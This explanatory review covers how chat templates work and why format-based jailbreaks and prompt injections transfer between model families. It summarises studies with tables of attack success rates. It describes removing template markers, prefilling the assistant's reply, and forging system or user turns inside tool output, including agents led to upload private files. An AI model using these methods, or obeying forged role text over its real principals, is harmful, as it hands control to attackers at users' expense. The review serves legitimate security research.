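# Why chat-format exploits transfer between unrelated language models

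## What is a chat format, and how can it be exploited?

A chat format, or chat template, is a fixed pattern of markers used to write a conversation as one sequence of text for a language model to process. Because the model has a single input, the developer's instructions, the user's question, earlier replies and any fetched web pages all arrive in the same sequence, and the markers show where one ends and the next begins. Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests in conversations formatted this way. An input that breaks or imitates the format can therefore make the model answer a request it would normally refuse, or follow instructions from the wrong source.

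Some exploits written around one company's chat format also work on another company's model, even though each developer picks its own markers. How often this happens, and why, depends on what unrelated models have in common, and bears on how general their safety training is.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a word or part of a word, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. A base model, the product of the first and largest stage of training, takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *ChatBug*). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. This repeats until the sequence reaches a maximum length or the model produces a token that marks the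 end of the text.

This loop continues the text, whether or not the continuation answers a question. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives the example of a base model that receives "What is 1+1?" and continues with "What is 2+2?", which is a good continuation if the text is a page of sums. Early users got answers by writing the prompt as a script with named speakers, which made an answer the most likely continuation. Developers later replaced these improvised scripts with formal markers.

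Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses OpenAI's InstructGPT to illustrate the usual stages. Developers first train the base model on a large amount of low-quality internet text. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of ideal assistant responses, train a second model to predict which of several responses people prefer, and use that model's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The conversations in the training data follow the chat template. Post-training also includes safety training, so a model learns most of what it learns about refusing from conversations in that template.

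An assistant is still a text predictor after chat training. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly available models, states, "All causal LMs, whether chat-trained or not, continue a sequence of tokens."

### The layout of a prompt

An application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with a role: the party it comes from. Before the model can process the list, software has to flatten it. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) mentions the choices this forces on a developer, such as how to represent the speakers and what to put before and between their messages. For a single question, Jiang and colleagues break the result into six pieces, which can be written as

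$$\text{prompt} = s + u + m + e + s + a$$

with + joining two pieces end to end. Here *s* is a marker that opens a turn, *u* names the user's role, *m* is the message, *e* is a marker that closes the turn, and *a* names the assistant's role.

Suppose a user types "What is the capital of Peru?" The application writes the opening marker, the word for the user's role, the question and the closing marker. It then writes another opening marker and the word for the assistant's role, leaving the assistant's turn open and empty. After post-training, the most likely continuation is an answer, so the model produces "Lima" and a closing marker. The software stops generating at that marker and shows the user "Lima". If the user then asks about Chile, the application adds the first answer and the new question in the same format and submits the whole sequence again.

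The unfinished turn at the end matters. Without it, as Hugging Face's guide explains, a model may carry on writing the user's message instead of replying to it. (A few formats have no marker before the reply and manage without.)

Current formats have more roles than these two. Ye and colleagues count five: system (the developer's standing instructions), user, assistant, the model's own reasoning, and tool output, which covers web pages, files and anything else a program fetches. Roles also differ in authority. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's two open-weight models follow the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Ranking tool output last makes sense because a stranger may have written it.

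Chat formats differ in their details. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct wraps each user message in a pair of markers, while Zephyr-7B puts a speaker label before each message. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that different model families express the same role with entirely different sequences of special tokens. Some formats also lack a role that others have. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), Gemma-2 had to run without the system prompt given to Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 because its template has no place for one. The template a model learned in training is its native format, and any other model's template is foreign to it.

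### Reserved tokens and text that looks like them

Most of the markers are special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as reserved vocabulary entries with structural meaning and no linguistic content. Mistral AI's early format shows why developers reserve them. According to the company's *Control Tokens*, its early software wrote each marker as ordinary characters, a word in brackets, and converted it to tokens along with the rest of the text. A user who typed the same characters got the same tokens, so the model couldn't tell a real turn boundary from a typed one.

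Mistral's later versions add token numbers that no typed text can produce. The application inserts these numbers directly, and a user who types the bracketed word now gets a few ordinary tokens for brackets and letters. The provider controls the markers in the sense that its software assembles the sequence and the user fills in only *m*.

That control holds only while the software keeps the two kinds of token apart. In OpenAI's tokenizer library, of which GeneNetwork hosts a copy, the encoding function by default raises an error on any text that matches a special token. According to a comment in the code, such tokens can "trick a model into doing something we don't want it to do". An application that switches off the check, or pastes a fetched web page into the prompt before encoding it, lets whoever wrote the page insert the markers.

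Control also depends on who runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model assembles the entire sequence and can change or omit any part of it. Jiang and colleagues' argument rests entirely on the fact that the model has learned to follow the template but users don't have to. With hosted models, what users can change depends on the interface. Jiang and colleagues could alter the format for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but the interfaces to Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude didn't allow it.

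Even if a provider reserves the marker tokens, a user can still write text that resembles a marker or sounds like another speaker. According to Ye and colleagues, the provider controls the tags, while the attacker controls the style.

### Three kinds of format exploit

In the simplest kind of exploit, the attacker leaves a harmful request unchanged but removes the format markers around it or replaces them with those of a different template. Jiang and colleagues call this a format mismatch. It can succeed to the extent that a model's refusals depend on the format in which it learned them.

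A different kind of exploit puts text into the assistant's own turn. The attacker's input continues past the word for the assistant's role and supplies the start of a cooperative reply, which the model is then most likely to continue in the same way. Developers use the same mechanism legitimately and call it prefilling. Hugging Face's guide, for example, shows how to start a reply with the first characters of a structured data record so that the model completes the record. Jiang and colleagues call the hostile version message overflow and argue that several dissimilar earlier jailbreaks succeed because they also start the model's reply for it.

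The remaining kind imitates a more trusted role. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools. They hid instructions in the tool output and wrapped them in forged role tags, as if a system message or a user's request had begun in the middle of a fetched document. One variant forges an entire earlier conversation in which a user and an assistant discuss and agree to the requested action. Imitation doesn't require markers. Ye and colleagues wrote passages in the style of a model's private reasoning and placed them in user messages and web pages.

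These exploits count as jailbreaks or prompt injections depending on whose rules the input breaks. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined "prompt injection", objected to using the term for jailbreaking. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines trusted and untrusted text (quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). NIST's taxonomy attributes prompt injection to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, the same flaw that long let attackers insert commands into databases through web forms.

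By these definitions, omitting the chat format or intruding into the assistant's turn is normally a jailbreak, because the user wants something the model would refuse. Forging roles in tool output is prompt injection, and the user is often the victim. A user who imitates a system message to get around a refusal is doing both. Ye and colleagues count such cases as prompt injection and exclude other jailbreaks, so their results may not be directly comparable with figures for jailbreaks in general.

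### What "transfer" can mean

In the strict sense, an exploit transfers when the same string works on a model other than the one it was developed on. NIST uses this sense when it calls attacks transferable if they affect "models beyond the model they are found on". This kind of transfer is the most informative because the attacker hasn't changed the string. If a string built around model A's markers also works on model B, B must be responding to something in that string, whether the markers, their general look or the wording inside them.

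Researchers also say an attack generalises when the same method works after someone rewrites it in the target's format. Chang and colleagues tested this in their main experiments by wrapping the hidden instruction in each target's own template and comparing it with the same instruction in plain text. On InjecAgent, a test set for agents, the template raised the attack success rate from 0.0% to 57.3% for GLM-4.5 and from 8.5% to 39.4% for Qwen-3, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% for Grok-2, whose template barely marks its roles. These results show that several developers have trained their models to defer to role markers. They don't show whether one model's markers affect another model, which Chang and colleagues tested separately using other models' templates.

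The weakest claim is that two models have the same type of weakness. *ChatBug*, whose subtitle calls the problem "a common vulnerability", found that format exploits raised the rate of harmful answers in all eight models tested, from Vicuna to Claude 3. Ye and colleagues likewise found four models that assigned roles more by style than by tag. Two developers who follow the same general recipe can arrive at the same flaw separately, so their models can share a weakness even if no string ever works on both.

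Jiang and colleagues also use "transferable" to describe safety training. Llama-3 kept refusing nearly every request under a foreign template, so the exploit failed, and they describe the model's alignment as transferring to the new format.

### Counting successes

Nearly all the evidence consists of attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge is usually a program, and the choice of program can greatly change the result.

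Suppose a researcher sends 100 harmful requests to a model. Forty replies are stock refusals, 25 contain the harmful content, and 35 are rambling or off topic. A judge that counts every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success gives a success rate of 60%. A judge that counts only replies with harmful content gives 25% for the same replies.

Jiang and colleagues tested 520 harmful instructions and scored the results with both a list of refusal phrases and Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise harmful text.

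| Attack and target | Refusal phrases | Moderator model |
|---|---|---|
| All format markers removed, Vicuna | 90.6% | 40.4% |
| Short text placed in the reply, Gemini | 70.2% | 83.5% |
| GCG, Llama-2 | 41.5% | 32.9% |
| GPTFuzzer, Llama-2 | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| ArtPrompt, Llama-2 | 73.1% | 5.8% |

When its chat markers were removed, Vicuna answered at least half the requests with replies that were neither refusals nor harmful according to the moderator. Exploits that remove the format may be especially likely to produce such replies, because a model outside its usual layout can start simply continuing the text, and a phrase-matching judge counts that as a success. Gemini showed the opposite mismatch, with at least 13% of its replies containing both a stock refusal phrase and harmful content, as might happen when a reply opens with an apology and then complies.

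The last three rows are jailbreaks that don't change the chat format. GCG searches automatically for effective prompts, GPTFuzzer mutates existing ones, and ArtPrompt replaces telltale words with pictures made of text characters. ArtPrompt is the strongest of the three when judged by refusal phrases but the weakest when judged by the moderator. The moderator counted about 30 successes in 520 attempts, while the refusal-phrase check counted 380.

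In studies of agents, judges score actions. Chang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent completes every step of the injected task. Ye and colleagues, in their agent experiments, count one as successful when the agent uploads a private file to a remote server. A garbled reply cannot pass for a success under these judges, but an agent that starts the injected task and stops halfway scores the same as one that ignored it. A 40% rate for an agent and a 40% rate for a chat model therefore measure different things, and a difference in rates between two models is evidence about transfer only when the same judge scored both.

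## How often does an exploit built for one model work on another family?

On open-weight models, a forged message in another family's chat format seldom works much better than the same message in plain text, and on one of the two benchmarks tried so far it usually works worse. Borrowed formats work more often on closed models. Both results come from ChatInject (Chang et al., ICLR 2026), which is still the main direct measurement of transfer between families.

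The attacker in this study controls only the tool output and can't see the user's request or the agent's instructions. Chang and colleagues tested six open-weight models (Qwen-3, GPT-oss, Llama-4, GLM-4.5, Kimi-K2 and Grok-2) and three closed ones (GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro), whose developers don't publish their chat formats. They wrapped the same hidden instructions in seven chat formats, those of the six open models and Google's Gemma-3.

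The tasks came from two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. In each of the 1,054 InjecAgent cases, the model receives one poisoned tool result, and the test is whether it then calls the attacker's tool. In each of the 389 AgentDojo cases, the agent works through a whole task in banking, travel booking or the messaging service Slack.

The plain-text control matters because injected instructions often work without any chat-format markers. On InjecAgent, Llama-4 carried out 50.1% of the plain-text instructions. Using another model family's chat format helps the attack only if the success rate is higher than that.

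### Foreign formats on open models

The averages and counts below are calculated from the rates Chang and colleagues published. For the closed models, they exclude formats from the same developer, such as GPT-oss's format used on GPT-4o.

| Targets and benchmark | Plain text | Native format | Other developers' formats | Results above plain text | Above by more than 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
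| Open, InjecAgent | 15% | 46% | 11% | 12 of 35 | 5 of 35 |
| Open, AgentDojo | 5% | 32% | 9% | 25 of 34 | 19 of 34 |
| Closed, InjecAgent | 4% | unknown | 15% | 14 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| Closed, AgentDojo | 8% | unknown | 14% | 11 of 18 | 10 of 18 |

On InjecAgent, foreign markers made the attack on open models weaker on average. Of the 35 results, 12 were above plain text and 17 were more than one percentage point below it, including every foreign format on Llama-4 and Grok-2. Seven of the 12 gains, all on GPT-oss and GLM-4.5, were between one and three extra successes in 1,054 attempts. The five larger gains were all on Qwen-3 and Kimi-K2. The attack's success rate rose from 15.6% to 53.7% on Kimi-K2 with Qwen-3's format, and from 8.6% to 35.8% on Qwen-3 with Kimi-K2's.

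On AgentDojo, by contrast, most pairs show gains over plain text. Many of these gains are small, and one percentage point is only about four cases. Llama-4's success rate under its own format is 17.2% in the study's main results and 19.0% in its transfer results, so a difference of a point or two means little. The 95% confidence interval lies wholly above that of plain text in 12 of the 34 AgentDojo results and four of the 35 InjecAgent results.

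Chang and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to AgentDojo's more complex environment. The plain-text baselines probably matter too. Plain text succeeded against Llama-4 in half the InjecAgent cases but only 1% of the AgentDojo cases, so every foreign format did worse than plain text on InjecAgent and better on AgentDojo. The baselines can't be the whole explanation, because plain text almost never worked on GPT-oss in either benchmark, yet Qwen-3's format raised the success rate against it to 10.8% on AgentDojo and had no effect on InjecAgent.

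The study's summary makes transfer look stronger than this. It describes Qwen-3's format as transferring strongly, with an average success rate of 21.4% on InjecAgent, but that average includes Qwen-3 itself. On the other five open models, the format averages 17.8%, against 16.5% for plain text. Without Kimi-K2, it averages less than plain text.

Chang and colleagues also built a wrapper that combines all the formats, for an attacker who doesn't know which model an agent runs on. It worked better than plain text on all three models they tried. This is a practical concern for anyone running an agent, but it isn't evidence of transfer between families, because the mixture always contained the target's own format. The cross-family runs also used only single forged instructions. Entire forged conversations worked better than single instructions when written in the target's own format (52.3% against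 45.9% on InjecAgent), but nobody seems to have measured how well they transfer between families.

### Why the native format does better

A forged marker from a model's own chat format can reach the model as a real reserved token, while a marker from another model's format normally arrives as ordinary text. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) checked 256 tokenizers that ship with popular open models and found that every one converts a typed marker into its reserved token by default.

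Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured how much the reserved token is worth. They gave each model two versions of the same poisoned tool result, identical in every character. In one version the native markers were reserved tokens, and in the other they were ordinary pieces of text. A control kept the reserved tokens and matched the second version's length, since splitting a marker makes the input longer. These are success rates for InjecAgent cases in which the attacker's tool does direct harm:

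| Model | Reserved tokens | Same markers as ordinary text | Plain text, no markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

Without the reserved tokens, the attack lost most of its strength on three of the four models. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, the marker text alone did worse than no markers at all, similar to the effect of foreign formats on Llama-4 and Grok-2 in ChatInject. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which responded nearly as strongly to the text of its markers as to the reserved tokens.

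Reserved tokens complicate any comparison between native and foreign formats. Chang and colleagues reached their models through a commercial intermediary, and as Zhan and colleagues point out, an outsider can't see how a hosted service converts text to tokens. Some of the gap between 46% and 11% may come from reserved tokens rather than from the layout or look of the format. The large gains between Qwen-3 and Kimi-K2 fit this account, because the two formats end a turn with exactly the same marker. A forgery in either format could give the other model one genuine reserved token. But Kimi-K2 also went from 15.6% to 40.4% under Llama-4's format, although the two share no marker, so a shared token can't explain every case.

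### Does similarity between formats predict transfer?

Chang and colleagues expected a foreign format to work better the more it resembles the target's own. To measure resemblance, they joined a format's role tags into one string and ran it through a language model. They then averaged the activation vectors of the model's last layer over all the tokens. If $h_M(T)$ is the average vector that model $M$ computes for format $T$, the similarity of two formats is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

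$$\text{sim}_M(T, T') = \frac{h_M(T) \cdot h_M(T')}{\lVert h_M(T) \rVert \, \lVert h_M(T') \rVert}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1, and is 1 when the vectors point the same way. It measures how similarly a particular model represents the formats, which may not match how similar they look on the page. To save computing power, Chang and colleagues took the vectors from smaller related models for three of their targets: Qwen-3, GPT-oss and Llama-4.

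On AgentDojo, exploits succeeded more often as similarity rose for all three targets, and the agents completed fewer of the user tasks. For Qwen-3, the success rates from the most to the least similar model were 47.0% (Kimi-K2), 36.0% (GPT-oss), 27.3% (Llama-4), 15.4% (GLM-4.5) and 19.2% (Grok-2), so only the last two are out of order.

The InjecAgent results support the idea less well. Kimi-K2's format again scored highest on Qwen-3, at 35.8%, but the other four all scored between 3.0% and 4.1%, below the 8.6% for plain text. On this benchmark, similarity predicted which foreign format would work best but was not useful for predicting how the others would perform.

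Another test replaced the letters in each model's native markers with characters from other alphabets that look nearly identical to a human reader but produce different tokens. The success rate on AgentDojo fell from 54.8% to 17.5% for Qwen-3, from 51.4% to 0.3% for GPT-oss and from 17.2% to 1.5% for Llama-4, roughly the same as for plain text. The similarity scores for these disguised markers were 0.33, 0.47 and 0.66 respectively, each lower than for any foreign format on the same model. The same score doesn't mean the same thing on every model, since Llama-4 had a higher score than Qwen-3 but a much lower success rate. The swap changed both the characters and the tokens, so the test can't show which change mattered.

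### What closed models respond to

On InjecAgent, switching from plain text to an open model's chat format raised the attack success rate against two closed models: from 9.6% to 31.7% for GPT-4o with Qwen-3's format, and from 2.3% to 50.9% for Grok-3 with Gemma-3's. Chang and colleagues infer that many closed models use formats structured like those of popular open models, and they even treat a high success rate as a sign that two formats are similar.

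Alternatively, some models may respond to anything that looks like role markup, even if it doesn't resemble their own. One way to compare the two explanations is to look at open formats from the same developer, which should be the most similar to a closed model's format.

| Closed model | Benchmark | Plain text | Same developer's open format | Best format from another developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
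| GPT-4o | InjecAgent | 9.6% | 23.6% | 31.7% (Qwen-3) |
| GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 6.4% | 40.1% | 31.4% (Kimi-K2) |
| Grok-3 | InjecAgent | 2.3% | 19.7% | 50.9% (Gemma-3) |
| Grok-3 | AgentDojo | 8.2% | 37.0% | 33.2% (Qwen-3) |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | InjecAgent | 1.4% | 20.2% | 27.4% (Qwen-3) |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | AgentDojo | 8.2% | 10.3% | 10.1% (Qwen-3) |

The developer's own format worked best for all three models on AgentDojo and for none of them on InjecAgent. An exploit's success rate is therefore not a consistent measure of how similar two formats are. If it were, the InjecAgent results would make Grok-3's format much closer to Google's than to Grok-2's, while the AgentDojo results would make it closer to Grok-2's.

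GPT-4o gives the strongest support for the inference. On InjecAgent, only the formats of Qwen-3, GPT-oss and Kimi-K2 raised the attack success rate against it, and the other four lowered it. A model that followed any markup wouldn't respond to only three of the seven formats. Gemini-2.5-Pro looks more like such a model on InjecAgent, where all seven formats raised the rate, but on AgentDojo five of the seven did worse than plain text.

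Yang and colleagues hid an instruction in data that five open models from different families were processing. The instruction told the models to output a particular string. They followed it 62.5% of the time when it had no markers, 99.9% when it came with a forged turn that used the model's own markers, and 93.0% when the forged turn used misspelled copies of those markers that contained no reserved tokens. In this setting, a rough imitation of a turn boundary worked nearly as well as a real one.

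Zhan and colleagues found much less tolerance for altered markers. Replacing the native markers with invented strings of the same length reduced attack success by 31 to 55 points on the five models they tested, which included a larger Qwen3. Even capitalising one letter in each marker reduced it by 39 points on Qwen3-8B, compared with the correctly spelled marker as ordinary text. The difference in tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. The InjecAgent cases involve using a harmful tool, and a model may need stronger evidence of authority to do that than to produce a harmless string.

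Yang and colleagues' results change in the same direction when one added sentence tells the model to treat the user's message as data. Plain-text injection then fell to 4.1% on Llama-3.1-8B and to zero on Ministral-3-8B, while forged turns with reserved tokens still succeeded 98.3% and 99.0% of the time. Without the reserved tokens, the same forged turns succeeded 50.0% and 23.3% of the time. Imitation markup still worked better than plain text, but no longer nearly as well as the real tokens.

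*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a test that asked Qwen3.5-27B whether a passage had come from a tool. Forged markers in Qwen's own style made the model answer wrongly every time, and so did forged markers in six other styles, all of them ordinary text. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to resist passages that imitate a user's content without any markers. Its accuracy rose to 36.2% with the six other styles but stayed at zero with Qwen's own.

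Many models seem to respond to role markup in general and more strongly to their own markers, and the difference is clearest when the model has some other reason to resist. A high success rate under a borrowed format could come from either response, so we can't infer a closed model's format from it. Testing invented markup on the closed models would have helped to distinguish the two responses. Chang and colleagues altered a tenth of the characters in their wrappers and found that they still beat plain text, but they tested this only on open models.

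### Interfaces that let the user begin the reply

Besides forging roles, an attacker can exploit the chat format by placing text at the start of the model's own reply. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, January 2026) made a much larger comparison of this exploit, across 32 open models from 13 families and a group of commercial models. For each harmful request, another language model wrote a sentence or two that sounded like an assistant starting to plan an answer. Li and colleagues put this text either at the end of the user's message or at the beginning of the assistant's reply. The wording was the same for every target, and only the surrounding template changed.

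Placing the text at the end of the user's message raised the average attack success rate by 3 to 5 points. Placing it at the start of the reply raised the rate by 35 to 41 points, and a stronger version raised it from 0.6% to 96.5% on Seed-OSS-36B. Models that reasoned before answering were more resistant. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the same attack succeeded 35.2% of the time against GPT-oss-120B when the model skipped its reasoning and 0% when it reasoned first.

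These rates are somewhat high for reasoning models because the judge counted a reply as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer contained harmful material. Across nine reasoning models on another test set, 32.5% of replies counted as unsafe, but only 16.6% of final answers did.

Li and colleagues could test the commercial models only in ways that each company's interface allows. They tested DeepSeek V3.2 through two interfaces, one that completes a reply the user has begun and one that fills a gap in a text. The rates are for AdvBench.

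| Commercial model | No attack | Attacker's text at the start of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, gap filling | 40.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reply completion | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.7% | 1.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that letting users write the start of the model's reply is a significant vulnerability. Their strongest evidence comes from DeepSeek, where the same model answered 1.7% of unmodified harmful requests through one interface and 40.6% through the other. This suggests that the interface can matter as much as the model's training.

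Anthropic's interface accepted the opening text as the start of Claude Sonnet 4.5's reply, but the model still refused nearly everything, so such an interface isn't enough by itself for the attack to work. The low figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues sent these models the same arrangement of messages without a documented feature for continuing a reply. The service may have treated the attacker's text as a finished earlier message. On Grok 4.1 Fast, a separate safety system returned errors. A failed attack on a hosted model may therefore be due to the interface or a filter rather than the model's own resistance.

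### Newer models

Edelman and colleagues published the most recent measurements across families in October 2026. They forged a conversation inside a tool result, using markers that reached the model as ordinary text and wording like a real user's. Because a model might refuse some actions no matter who asked, they also had the actual user ask for the same actions. On AgentDojo's office tasks, GPT-5.4 carried out the forged requests 96% as often as the real ones. The figure was 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 66% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 63% for Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, it was 104%, which is within the margin of error of 100%.

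In a simpler test that mixed harmless and harmful tasks, the forgery succeeded at least 98% of the time on five closed models and 72.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results come from a setting that favoured the attacker, who could insert text into a tool result without the software altering any characters. AgentDojo's default output format does alter some characters, and with it the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Claude Opus 5. With another common output format, it worked on both.

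So recent closed models from three developers remain vulnerable to forged roles. The experiment doesn't show how much the markers contributed, because it didn't test the same request without them. It also didn't compare formats from different families. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public test of format exploits across families on GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4.

### Which kind of transfer the results support

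Only ChatInject's foreign-format runs test transfer in the strict sense, where the string is left unchanged. They give clear evidence of transfer between Qwen-3 and Kimi-K2 in both directions, between several other pairs on AgentDojo, and to Grok-3 under most formats. They give evidence against it for most pairs of open models on InjecAgent. Edelman and colleagues came close to a strict test when they fooled Qwen3.5-27B with forgeries in six other styles, but they didn't check whether each forgery also works on a model that uses that style.

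ChatInject's native-format results and Li and colleagues' comparison support the broader claim that one method works on many families after an attacker adapts it to each family's format. Li and colleagues' evidence is somewhat stronger because they kept the wording the same across targets and changed only the template around it.

The tests by Yang, Zhan and Edelman and their colleagues mostly show that models from different developers have the same type of weakness. That is reason for concern for anyone who runs an agent, but it is weak evidence about whether an exploit built for one model works on another.

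## How did unrelated models come to share chat conventions?

Developers train their models on much of the same web text, some of the same example conversations and, in many cases, each other's outputs. They also borrow one another's template designs. Public records document each route for some models, but the leading developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders mostly have to infer how much each route contributed to a particular model.

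### Dialogue in pretraining text

Developers train base models on a large amount of human conversation before training them to chat. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web pages into 24 formats. The pages came from Common Crawl, a public web archive and the main source for many training sets. They also calculated how two popular quality filters change the mix of formats.

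| Format | Unfiltered | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Transcripts and interviews | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Total | 11.6% | 7.3% | 20.1% |

The FineWeb-Edu filter favours educational pages, while the DCLM filter favours pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. A developer who uses DCLM therefore gets nearly three times as much conversational text as one who uses FineWeb-Edu. Using DCLM may also make a base model write more like GPT-4, even if its training data contains none of GPT-4's replies.

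*Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a study of more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots, describes conversational text as sparse. Homepages, news articles and blogs made up over 65% of its documents. The two studies use different categories, and a forum thread is only loosely a conversation, so the 11.6% is probably a generous estimate. But even a small share of a web corpus is a lot of text. In Wettig and colleagues' sample, transcripts and interviews alone come to about 5 billion tokens. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) gives about 0.6 billion tokens as a typical size for the first stage of post-training. Some corpora also add dialogue deliberately. *Common Corpus* (2025) includes text from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and transcripts of about two million YouTube videos.

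In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) turned Anthropic's base models into assistants by putting 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, before the user's question. The label "Human:" marked the person's turns. When the model generated that label to begin the person's next turn, the software ended the reply. None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. ChatGPT didn't exist yet, so the models must have learned most of this behaviour from text about people rather than from chatbot transcripts.

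Newer base models may have learned chat conventions from chatbot conversations on the web. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gave a Mistral base model a log in which a chatbot introduces itself, then had it write the user's next message. The model wrote "What can you teach me?", a natural way to continue. It could have learned this pattern from the web, which already contained many chatbot conversations when Mistral released the model in 2025.

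### How little training produces an assistant

If base models can already continue a dialogue, turning one into an assistant shouldn't take much training. *LIMA* (2023) tested this by fine-tuning a base model on only 1,000 prompts and responses, many of them from question-and-answer forums. It proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis: a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which formats to use when talking to users.

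Other researchers did not change the model's weights. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, gave the base version of Llama-2 an average of nine example exchanges, chosen to suit each question, and found it comparable to strong fine-tuned models. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) needed only three fixed examples and a system prompt. It also compared the next-token probabilities of base models with those of their chat-trained versions, and found that chat training had mainly taught the style of a responsible AI assistant.

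These experiments show that a base model can quickly adopt the assistant's role. However, each experiment gave the model examples of that role, so they don't show that it is the model's default. A good answer to an ordinary question is also weak evidence about how the model handles a harmful one.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) extracted a direction in activation space associated with the assistant persona from the chat-trained versions of Google's Gemma 2 27B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. When the researchers shifted the corresponding base models' activations along this direction, the models tended to describe themselves as helpful kinds of people. The study concludes that the persona comes mainly from human characters in the pretraining text and becomes associated with being an AI only in post-training.

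Šekrst searched the training data of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for the stock phrases in which chatbots deny being conscious. The phrases were almost absent from the pretraining text, even though it includes some chatbot transcripts, but common in the small set of example conversations used to train the model afterwards. When she removed the chat template, the chat-trained models mostly went back to describing themselves as the base model had. Her models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones. Still, it suggests that pretraining explains why unrelated models can take turns in a conversation, but not why so many of them sound like the same assistant.

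### Shared example conversations

Developers who want example conversations can write their own or use a public set, and OASST1 is one of the best known. Volunteers wrote it, and *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reproduces their instructions, which prohibited pasting in text from ChatGPT. University of Washington researchers used part of OASST1 to train a model called Guanaco.

Other sets consist of conversations with commercial chatbots. Vicuna is a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a site called ShareGPT. OLMo 2's example conversations are a version of Tülu 3, a set the Allen Institute also made. Tülu 3 includes part of OASST1 and many GPT-4 conversations from a public log called WildChat, so some of what OLMo 2 learned about being an assistant came from OpenAI's model.

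This kind of sharing is well documented for research models, whose developers say what data they used. None of the nine models in Chang and colleagues' transfer tests has a published post-training dataset. Their developers may well have used the same public conversations, but nobody outside the companies can check how many.

### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is legal and common, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation was in mainstream industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

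Several of the cases come from the researchers' own papers. In November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. These papers show that OpenAI's outputs were used to train some Qwen models, but not how much they contributed to the main Qwen releases.

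A model can also learn from another company's outputs by accident. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the web pages used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3-Base included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and says that DeepSeek did not include them on purpose. Any developer that collected recent web pages probably picked up some of the same text.

#### The accusations of 2026

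American companies and officials say that deliberate copying goes much further than the published cases. Just Security traces the claims to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar accusations against several Chinese companies in early 2026, and the White House followed in April, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

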